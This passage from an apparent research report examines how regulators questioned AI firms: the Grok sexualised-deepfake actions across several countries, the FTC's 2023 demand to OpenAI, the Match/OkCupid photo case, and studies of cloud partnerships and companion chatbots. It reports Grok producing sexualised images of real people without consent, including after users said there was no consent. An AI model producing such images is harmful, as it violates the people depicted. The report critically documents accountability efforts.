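| Indonesia's communications ministry | 10 January: block on Grok and a summons to X | Not published | X sent a letter listing its safeguards | Access restored, on conditions, on 1 February |
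| California's attorney general | 14 January: investigation of xAI. 16 January: cease-and-desist letter | Five days to report the steps taken | Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok | No public outcome known |
| Irish DPC | 17 February: inquiry under the GDPR | Not published | X had been in contact with the DPC for several weeks | No decision known |

These demands differed greatly in force. India threatened to remove X's legal immunity for what its users post, which could expose the company to lawsuits and prosecutions over that content. Indonesia and Malaysia could block access to Grok. Ofcom's first approach does not seem to have been a formal demand for information. Ofcom (2026) wrote that it "urgently made contact" and set a firm deadline. It sent its first legally binding requests in the week after it opened its investigation, according to its February update (Ofcom,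 2026).

The Irish inquiry is separate from the DPC's older one into how X trained Grok. Britain's ICO also opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February.

### What made X restrict the tool

X changed the tool in two steps:

- On 9 January it limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. People who did not pay could still use the separate Grok app.
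- On 14 January (the next day in Britain) it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever was asking. It also said it would geoblock the creation of such images in places where they are illegal.

Any of several pressures could have prompted the first change. It came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that questions had an effect, but also a day after the Commission's preservation order and Malaysia's second notice, two days after India's extended deadline, and about two weeks into a public scandal. Blocking can't have prompted it, since Indonesia acted a day after the change, although X may have expected a block.

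The second change is harder to explain because so much happened in the five days before it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened its investigation, and California announced its own on the day X acted. CMS links X's restrictions to mounting pressure after the British and Californian inquiries, but that can be true only of the second restriction, since the first came before either inquiry.

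Malaysia may have gained little by blocking Grok. Its regulator asked twice, found the answers inadequate, and then imposed the block. It restored access 12 days later, once it was satisfied with X's safeguards. But X had tightened the tool worldwide three days into the block, so Malaysia might have received most of the same protection without it.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but neither had yet proposed a fine. Still, the second restriction suggests that the law mattered to X. It depended on whether an image was illegal in the user's country, and a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to make that distinction. This does not show which authority X feared most, and the ban on editing, which applied everywhere, could equally have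 been a response to public anger.

Musk's public comments are a poor guide to what his company was doing. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that he accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. Meanwhile, X was answering Ofcom on time and restricting the tool. The company's internal messages from that week would probably reveal the motive, but X has not published them.

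It is also unclear how well the restrictions worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok had still produced sexualised images when prompted, even after users said that the people in them had not consented. The story gives no date for this, but it probably refers to tests that Reuters ran in January. If so, the tests show that the new safeguards were weak at the start, but not how well they worked by the autumn.

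One later change is much easier to trace to a regulator, because there was no comparable scandal or block over the fault involved. While reviewing its evidence, Ofcom noticed that some accounts with no proof of age could still open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. It told X, which fixed the problem immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). But the fault was not directly related to the uses of Grok that had led to the investigation, and it was probably easy to fix, so the repair is weak evidence of what X would do if a regulator questioned a feature the company valued.

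### Why a regulator asks a company to keep documents first

The Commission's order of 8 January required X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. X did not have to hand anything over. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the order told a platform to "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them" (quoted in Tsimitakis, 2026, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*). The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described the order as preventive, and the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into the images.

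A regulator needs time to prepare a request for content because it has to work out which documents exist and which it needs. In the meantime, a company may lose evidence without meaning to hide anything. Many companies delete old chat messages automatically, and engineers overwrite a model's instructions and filters whenever they improve them. This was a danger with Grok because X was under pressure to change the tool as fast as possible, and it introduced its first restriction the day after the order. If nobody had saved the earlier settings, the changes could have erased the evidence of what had gone wrong.

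A preservation order is also easy to justify because it mainly requires a company to store documents, exposes no trade secrets and does not imply that anyone has broken the law. But if a platform deletes documents it was ordered to keep, the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, without having to prove what the documents contained.

The order extended an earlier one about X's recommendation algorithms, according to VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*. The Commission was still assessing X's formal answer to a request for information. The order's weakness is that it expires at the end of 2026. The investigation is still open in December, so the Commission has only a few weeks left to extend the order or make sure it already has what it needs.

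### The chatbots that Ofcom could not investigate

Ofcom's power over Grok depended on where somebody used it. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. In its February update, Ofcom explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if the chatbot

1. lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users,
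2. does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers, and
3. cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions comes under the Act, but much of what it produces may still fall outside. Suppose a man wants a picture of a colleague in her underwear. If he asks the Grok account on X and the picture appears in a public thread, X's duties to deal with illegal content apply. If he makes the same picture in a standalone chatbot and keeps it, the illegal content duties do not apply, assuming the chatbot did not search the internet and he could not share the result with its other users. If he later posts it on X, Ofcom can ask how X handled the post, but it still cannot ask the chatbot's developer to answer for making it.

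The rules on pornography fill only a small part of this gap. If the picture is pornographic, the service may have to check that its users are adults, which protects children from seeing it but doesn't help the colleague.

Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks its service posed, and was considering investigating whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert slightly overstates Ofcom's position when it says Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction.

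Other British laws covered some of the same conduct. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime, and from 6 February 2026 it was also a crime to create or request one. The police handle those offences. The ICO is better placed than Ofcom to examine the tool, because privacy law applies to the use of somebody's photograph whether or not the result reaches another user. Its investigation covers how xAI developed Grok and whether the company built in suitable safeguards.

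Ofcom's reading of the Act is defensible, because Parliament designed the Act mainly around social networks and search engines. But the gap gave developers an odd incentive, since a company could have escaped Ofcom's illegal-content rules by removing an image tool from its social network while still letting people make the images in a private app. The government had said in December 2025 that it would look at how to regulate chatbots.

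### Slow cases in London and Brussels

Ofcom opened a formal investigation seven days after first contacting X. Nine months later, it had used its formal powers to gather what it called an extensive amount of information, but had not issued a provisional decision. On 14 October 2026 it narrowed the case to illegal content, giving speed as one reason. It stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful material without making a finding, and may return to them. It promised another update before the end of the year.

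In addition to using X's answers, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. A regulator can use a company's written description of a safeguard to decide what to test, and the tests can show whether the safeguard works. Ofcom has not published the results of its tests.

In another case, X, Meta and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and lost. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reported that the court held the companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. American courts take a similar approach to FTC demands. The ruling leaves X with a poor chance of blocking similar questions about Grok.

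The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, more than three months before the scandal, PPC Land reported. Some of them concerned the chatbot's antisemitic posts earlier that year. X still offered the image tool in the form it did, and there is no sign that the Commission knew about the tool's weaknesses in time.

X should arguably have reported to the European Commission before launching Grok's image tool. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission an extra report before they launch a feature that could seriously change those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists this extra report among the duties under investigation. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk.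 One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X could answer that xAI, not X, provides Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. Her conclusion seems right for the Grok account that posts on X, which users encounter only there. It would be less obviously right for the separate app.

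In its formal investigation, the Commission can send more requests, hold interviews and inspect premises, and it can impose interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes, according to Mann (2026), in *EC probes Grok, X*. Vergnolle wrote that the Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification apps began to apply. She questions whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

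Politics makes enforcement harder. In September the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to a €120 million fine that the Commission had imposed in December 2025 for other breaches of the Digital Services Act (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). But X was also complying with parts of that decision. In July the Commission approved its plan for meeting its transparency duties and giving researchers access to data (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). X seems able to fight a fine while changing its service, so its court case does not mean that it would ignore an order about Grok.

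### The criminal inquiry in France

Prosecutors in Paris are conducting a criminal inquiry, so individuals could end up on trial. The inquiry began a year before the Grok images, with two reports about X in January 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026), the prosecutors asked for access to X's recommendation engine and to data on users' posts in July 2025, and Musk has been defiant ever since. Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* reported that investigators also complained that X had failed to provide basic subscriber information in several hate speech cases.

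On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, reported thousands of sexual deepfakes made by Grok. Prosecutors added the deepfakes to the existing inquiry. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

A month later, on 3 February, cybercrime officers searched X's French offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's prosecution service, announced that it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to interviews on 20 April and wanted to question employees as witnesses the same week. It listed suspected offences including complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of minors, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial and tampering with a data system.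 It called its approach at that stage "constructive", because it aimed to make X comply with French law, and said the interviews would let Musk and Yaccarino explain their position and any planned changes.

In a statement reproduced by LexisNexis, X denied any wrongdoing and called the search an "abusive act of law enforcement theater" with illegitimate political objectives. It also pointed out that prosecutors had publicised the raid widely. The interviews were voluntary, so Musk broke no order when he failed to appear (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*). The prosecutors replied only that they had "taken note".

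The Parquet de Paris (2026) answered more fully in May, when it announced that it had passed the case to investigating judges and added suspected offences over X's handling of personal data and private messages. It repeated that the case had begun with reports from others, and that its purpose was to uphold the law and protect victims, which required platforms to comply with French legislation.

The prosecutors have the stronger argument about the images themselves. Sexual pictures of children are illegal in nearly every country, and regulators with very different politics objected to them within days. X's complaint about the breadth of the case has more merit. Fortune (2026) reported that in the spring the prosecutors told American authorities of a suspicion that somebody had staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. That serious accusation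 has little public evidence behind it, and the offences listed in May do not include market manipulation.

The US Justice Department refused to help the French investigation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune cited. The refusal may matter more than Musk's absence, because many of the people and records investigators would need to understand Grok's safeguards are presumably in the United States.

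The French prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, the step before a possible trial. If any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explained. In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecution service's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). The judges had apparently not yet made that decision, which is theirs to make.

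## The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI, and a demand that went to court

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI 49 questions about ChatGPT and its other products. The company promised to cooperate, but no outcome seems to have become public by early December 2026. The FTC had sent an earlier demand, in 2020, to the dating company Match Group about users' photographs that a face recognition developer had obtained. Match withheld documents, and the FTC sued. The case ended in a public settlement in March 2026, eleven and a half years after the developer got the photographs.

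### What the FTC wanted to know about ChatGPT

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI was supposed to be confidential, but someone leaked the civil investigative demand (CID) to the *Washington Post*. *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers* (Zakrzewski, 2023) reported on 13 July 2023 that the agency had sent OpenAI the demand that week, and the newspaper published a redacted copy. The FTC asked for 17 classes of documents as well as answers to its questions, according to *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Mintz.

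The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law in either of two ways:

- through unfair or deceptive practices in privacy or data security
- through unfair or deceptive practices that risked harming consumers, including their reputations.

A practice is deceptive if a company misrepresents or leaves out something material. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

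The FTC had often used the first theory against technology companies, but the second was less familiar. Mintz cites a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people who used Prozac. Those people were harmed by the release of true information, whereas the FTC was now asking about a chatbot that could make up false information about a person.

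Some of the questions covered the same ground as those of Italy's Garante, which had asked about the March 2023 leak three months earlier. Others give a better idea of what the FTC was looking for:

- Training data: what data had OpenAI used for each model, where had it come from, and how had the company vetted it?
- Testing: how did OpenAI assess the safety of a product before launch?
- False statements: what had it done to test whether its products would say false or disparaging things about real people, and how did it handle complaints?
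- Public figures: how did it decide whether someone was a public figure, and did its models treat such people differently? American defamation law makes a similar distinction, so the FTC may have been thinking along those lines.
- Attacks: had anyone used "prompt injection" against its models, which means slipping in instructions that make a model ignore its rules?
- Known risks: when had ChatGPT caused the problems, such as disinformation, that OpenAI had described in its own safety report on GPT-4?

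Alston & Bird, another law firm, noted that the FTC also intended to determine whether it should seek money from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to cooperate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter the same day that it was "very disappointing to see the FTC's request start with a leak" (The National, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe*, 2023). He said the leak did not help build trust, but that OpenAI was confident it followed the law and would work with the FTC. He also said that OpenAI designed its systems to learn about the world, not about private individuals (Hamilton, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, 2023). That was an early answer to the FTC's questions about people's reputations, though a system's design does not show what it produces.

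The strongest public objection came from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator. The Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published his letter of 11 September to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, in which he argued that Congress had never authorised the agency to police AI in this way. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*, he also objected that the FTC wanted OpenAI to "snitch on users" who had written prompts to get around ChatGPT's filters.

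Cruz had a point about those users, because a company that reports how people evade its filters may have to reveal what they typed. His argument about authority probably would not have helped OpenAI in court at that stage under the Morton Salt test. There is no public sign that OpenAI petitioned to quash the demand or that the FTC sued to enforce it. OpenAI probably answered enough of the demand to avoid a lawsuit.

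Nobody outside the FTC and OpenAI seems to know what the answers contained. Wayne's *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (2025), a public records request on the website MuckRock, asked for the whole investigative file in March. The FTC acknowledged the request, but the correspondence on the site includes no records from the investigation. Wayne had described the investigation as an inquiry into anticompetitive practices, which may have hurt the request.

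The FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of its investigation. It sent OpenAI a new demand in October 2026, but that does not show what happened to the 2023 one. The agency may have closed that investigation quietly, as it did in 2015 with an investigation of OkCupid, a dating site that Match owns. Outsiders can read about the OkCupid investigation only because Match later fought a different demand in court.

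### How a new government can end an inquiry

The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and staff need their vote to file a complaint. If new commissioners dislike an investigation, they can close it, never authorise a lawsuit, or narrow it by dropping one of its legal theories. The company may already have handed over thousands of pages, but the FTC does not have to publish what it learned.

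In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration and make sure that they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review final orders and court settlements, and to seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. The first instruction clearly covered the OpenAI investigation.

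Under the second instruction, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. In September 2024 the FTC had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people, because one of its features could write product reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and the order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any AI service that generated reviews or testimonials.

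The FTC set that order aside on 22 December 2025, just over a year later. Only two of its five seats were filled by then, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), and the two commissioners voted 2-0. They wrote in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had described no violation of the law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of customers who had. They argued that the complaint's legal theory would also have allowed the FTC to pursue the makers of pencils and typewriters.

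The legal objection is serious. The FTC had found that some customers generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, which is suspicious but does not prove that they deceived anybody. But the commissioners cited no new facts. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it cancelled the order, had voted against it in 2024 for much the same reasons. The commission's majority had since changed, and the new majority cancelled a settlement that Rytr had already signed.

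By the same reasoning, the FTC's second theory against OpenAI looks more vulnerable than its first. A chatbot that sometimes says false things about people has many legitimate uses. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm". A broken promise about privacy fits that description better. But no public document shows that the review changed the OpenAI case. The FTC had also announced no result in the 18 months before the change of government, so politics may not explain the lack of an announcement.

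A company that expects friendlier commissioners has a reason to answer slowly, but delay does not always work. The Match investigation began in the last year of Donald Trump's first term, continued through Joe Biden's presidency, and ended in a settlement in Trump's second term.

### Three million photographs from OkCupid

Match bought OkCupid in 2011. In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, a young company developing image recognition, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of users' photographs. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photographs, along with users' demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, though OkCupid's founders had invested in it, and the companies signed no agreement on how it could use the data.

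OkCupid said in its privacy policy that it shared personal information only with service providers, business partners and companies in the same group, or where the law required it. It promised to tell users about any other sharing and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai fit none of these categories and that OkCupid never told its users.

In November 2014, two months after the transfer, the FTC sent OkCupid a demand in an unrelated investigation. OkCupid answered that it had shared users' personal information with outsiders only in aggregated or anonymised form. If the FTC's later account is right, that answer was false. The agency had little reason to doubt it until somebody else uncovered the transfer, which illustrates a weakness of written questions.

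In July 2019, the *New York Times* reported that Clarifai had built its face database with photographs from OkCupid. OkCupid denied having released users' information to Clarifai. A private lawsuit against Clarifai in Illinois failed in 2021. According to Privacy World's *Following Court Win on BIPA Claims, FTC Ramps Up Investigation* (2022), the judge found that Clarifai did too little business in the state to be sued there, having earned seven cents from two customers. The FTC's inquiry was therefore the best remaining chance of finding out what had happened.

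### What Match gave the FTC and what it withheld

In February 2020, the FTC told Match to preserve its documents, and on 19 March it sent the CID. In *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Match Grp* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the next two years. By the end of May 2020, Match had answered the written questions and produced about 600 pages, and it expected the case to close. In August, FTC staff told Match its response was deficient.

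The two sides first disagreed about the scope of Match's search, which the FTC said used too few search terms and covered too few employees' files. Match sent 23 more documents that autumn. In May and June 2021 the agency questioned current and former employees under oath. Match called the whole process duplicative and unduly burdensome.

The larger dispute was over legal privilege, which lets a company withhold particular documents even when the demand itself is lawful. The FTC therefore could not win it just by passing the lenient Morton Salt test. Match relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and on the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared because a lawsuit is likely. By September 2021, Match's list of withheld documents had 271 entries.

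Many of the documents concerned its response to the *Times*. According to the FTC, Match had a "blanket corporate policy" of treating any press question about privacy as the first sign of a lawsuit. The agency replied that some of the documents were written before any lawyer was involved, that others were exchanges between non-lawyers, and that the company had ordinary business reasons for writing them.

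Both positions had some merit. An article about secretly shared photographs could easily lead to litigation, and this one did. But a company has to answer reporters and worried customers whether or not anyone sues. If every such exchange were privileged, a regulator could rarely find out how a company had decided what to tell the public.

On 26 May 2022 the FTC asked the federal court to order Match to produce 136 documents. Match then asked the court to keep most of the record sealed, and for permission to look for evidence that the FTC had sued for an improper purpose. The court refused both requests on 1 May 2023, but did not rule on privilege until more than two years later. According to Match Group's annual report for 2025, the court granted the FTC's petition in part and denied it in part on 20 June 2025. The FTC later called this "successful enforcement", although the court had denied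 part of its petition.

Such lawsuits are rare. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2025) counted four proceedings to enforce subpoenas and CIDs among 132 court cases, and the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026) counted one among 142.

### From the transfer to the settlement

On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed its complaint against Match Group Americas and OkCupid's operating company, together with a settlement.

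| Stage | Dates | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the photographs to the FTC's demand | September 2014 to 19 March 2020 | 5 years 6 months |
| Demand to lawsuit | 19 March 2020 to 26 May 2022 | 2 years 2 months |
| Lawsuit to ruling on the documents | 26 May 2022 to 20 June 2025 | 3 years 1 month |
| Ruling to settlement | 20 June 2025 to 30 March 2026 | 9 months |
| Whole period | September 2014 to 30 March 2026 | 11 years 6 months |

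The FTC took six years to get from its demand to a result, and the dispute over documents was before the court for about half of that time. In the 2016 Tracers case, a judge enforced a demand in four months. Match's resistance caused much of the delay, but the court could have shortened it considerably.

The documents probably helped the FTC. In its complaint, the agency alleged that executives at both companies had prepared a statement for the *Times* that obscured OkCupid's part in the transfer, and many of the disputed papers were about that statement. The FTC might also have learned this from the 2021 testimony.

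### What the companies had to do

In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but agreed not to misrepresent how they collect, use, share or protect personal information. Misleading customers about this was already illegal, but breaking a court order can also be punished as contempt. The ban applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that replaces it, not to Tinder or Hinge, which belong to the same group. The order lasts 20 years.

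It also gives the FTC a much faster way to get answers. When the agency sends a written request to check compliance, the companies have 14 days to provide sworn information.

OkCupid and Match did not have to pay anything. The FTC cannot impose fines for this type of violation, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Match said the practices "do not reflect how OkCupid operates today", according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing*. That may well be true after so long, and it made a ban on future deception less useful to the people in the photographs.

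On 7 April 2026, eight days after the filing, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photographs, although the settlement did not require anyone to delete them and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models it had trained on them. X did not have to delete its Grok models when it settled with the Irish regulator in 2024. In July 2019, Match had asked Clarifai to destroy the photographs and anything derived from them. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, and after more than a decade they were probably worth little to it.

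## Demands made for a study: AI partnerships and companion chatbots

The FTC has twice used 6(b) orders to study AI companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it asked five companies about the deals between cloud providers and AI developers, and a year later it published a report that left out the companies' confidential information. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It does not seem to have published anything about their answers.

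Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, put similar questions to four smaller chatbot companies in October 2025. Five months later it published a summary of their answers that named each company.

### Five questions about the cloud partnerships

By late 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had done the same with Anthropic. The developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services, where they trained and ran their models. On 25 January 2024 the FTC sent orders to all five companies (in Google's case, to its parent, Alphabet). The deals were changing quickly, so it kept the orders to five requests:

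- the contracts, and each company's reasons for signing them
- the investor's influence over the developer's products, prices, staff and board
- internal studies of how the deal might affect competition
- senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusive or privileged access and on the supply of cloud computing
- everything the company had given to other governments that were asking about the same subjects.

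The last request saved the FTC some work, because competition authorities in Britain, France and the EU were looking at some of the same deals. The companies supplied information until September 2024. On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, the agency's technology staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

### What the internal documents added

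Journalists had already reported the largest numbers. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The companies' internal documents added details that outsiders did not have:

- Linked deals: one company had said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's promise to buy cloud services. Documents from several companies suggested that they saw the two as linked. One cloud provider listed the sale of cloud services first among its reasons for the partnership.
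- Release dates: at least one developer could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- Training data: at least one cloud provider had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it.
- Sales figures: at least one cloud provider could see how many customers its partner had and how its revenue changed from week to week. All three cloud providers were also developing models of their own.
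- Engineers: one company called the employees it exchanged with its partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.
- Scarce chips: in 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods.

The finding about linked deals is the best argument for using a legal order, because companies answering a voluntary questionnaire would probably have repeated what they had already said publicly.

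### What the FTC left out

The FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information when it publishes the results of a 6(b) study, so staff blacked out names and figures and referred to "at least one" partnership. Readers learn that some developer's output was going to train a rival's models, but not whether the developer was OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff also wrote that some discounts on computing were much larger than certain advertised ones, without giving their size.

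These omissions make the report much less useful to anyone who deals with the companies. A startup choosing a cloud provider, for instance, can't tell which of the three had run short of chips. The FTC has the full documents and could use them to decide whether to investigate further.

### How the commissioners divided

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans dissented from the staff's discussion of possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that discussion speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Melissa Holyoak joined him. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, valued the detail about the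 partnerships but also wanted the FTC to consider whether such contracts might restrict free speech.

Lina Khan, then the chair, was more confident. She said the report showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need, according to the FTC. Ferguson's caution seems to fit the evidence better. Staff admitted that they would need information from other companies to judge the effect on competition, and they wrote mostly about what the partnerships "could" do. But the part Ferguson wanted people to skip includes some of the best evidence, the document about startups and scarce chips.

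*FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, concluded that the agency had looked for harm to competition and found none. That is a little unfair, because staff had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, but no FTC case about the partnerships seems to have followed. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, during the study, and Reuters linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny. That scrutiny did not come only from the FTC, because European authorities were examining the same partnership.

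### What the FTC asked about companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC, which Ferguson now chaired, announced orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners then in office voted for the orders. The FTC wanted to know how the companies test and monitor chatbots that can behave like a friend or confidant, and what they do to limit harm to children and teenagers.

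Both Holyoak and the third commissioner, Mark Meador, expressed concern about possible wrongdoing. According to The Washington Times (2025), Holyoak mentioned reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing chatbots without enough protection for young users. Meador cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after discussing it with ChatGPT. So although the FTC was formally conducting a study, the companies had good reason to treat their answers as possible evidence.

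They had 45 days from receiving the order to reply, or until about 26 October if it reached them on the day of the announcement. Within the first 14 days they had to tell staff which information they did not hold. An official of each company had to swear to the answers, which covered the period since January 2022. According to the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the questions included:

- how many people used each chatbot every month, for how long, and how much revenue it earned, all broken down by age group
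- which designs or features the company had used to keep people chatting
- the 100 most popular characters in each age group
- how the company decided whether to allow sexual conversations, and how common they were among minors
- which risks it had tested for before release, who had approved the release, and which safety measures it had considered and rejected
- every output that the company had linked to harm or to a common complaint, with its date and the user's age group.

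To answer these questions, a company that had rejected a safety measure because it made teenagers chat less would have to disclose that under oath. But the FTC was asking for far more than it had in 2024, when five requests to five companies took about eight months to answer, so it seems unlikely that all seven companies answered everything in 45 days.

### Safety changes before and after the orders

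Several of the companies announced protections for teenagers that autumn, but some had done so before the FTC wrote to them:

- 29 August 2025: Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them.
- 2 September: OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT within a month. It launched them on 29 September.
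- 16 September: OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate users' ages and give those under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT.
- 17 October: Meta announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters.
- 29 October: Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

The first two announcements can't have been responses to the orders. Raine's parents had sued OpenAI in late August, and Reuters had reported that month that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The strongest evidence that the orders had an effect comes from Character.AI, which gave up a central part of its product for minors and mentioned questions from regulators as well as press reports in explaining the decision. But the company was also fighting lawsuits by families whose children had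 died or harmed themselves.

By early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders, the FTC did not appear to have published a report or announced an enforcement case based on the answers. Its 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies concerns broader risks from AI. The FTC may still report on the chatbot study, since it took almost four years to report on a social media study that it began in December 2020. But the chatbots have already changed a good deal since the companies had to describe them.

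### Four companies answer Australia

eSafety sent its notices on 16 October 2025 to the makers of Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It asked how they had protected children between July and September of that year. A company that failed to comply risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. That is hundreds of times the daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order.

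The regulator published its summary on 24 March 2026, as MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026) reported. The main answers below come from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

| Service | When it found an underage user | When a user mentioned self-harm | Safety staff | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Banned or suspended the account | Directed the user to help if the message matched a list of terms | 37 | Age checks and no open-ended chat for under-18s in Australia, from early 2026 |
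| Chai | Took no action | Had a separate model reply; eSafety found no referral to help | 6.5 | No free chats in Australia, as of 8 March 2026 |
| Nomi | Banned or suspended the account | No referral to help | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | Made or planned improvements to age checks and detection of self-harm material |
| Chub AI | Banned or suspended the account | Did not try to detect it | None | Had blocked Australia on 1 October 2025 |

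None of the four had a reliable way to find out its users' ages. They relied on app store age ratings, the ages users gave, or both. Apple's rating kept children out only if their parents had switched on parental controls. Character.AI had a stricter version for users under 18, but a child who gave a false age could get the adult one.

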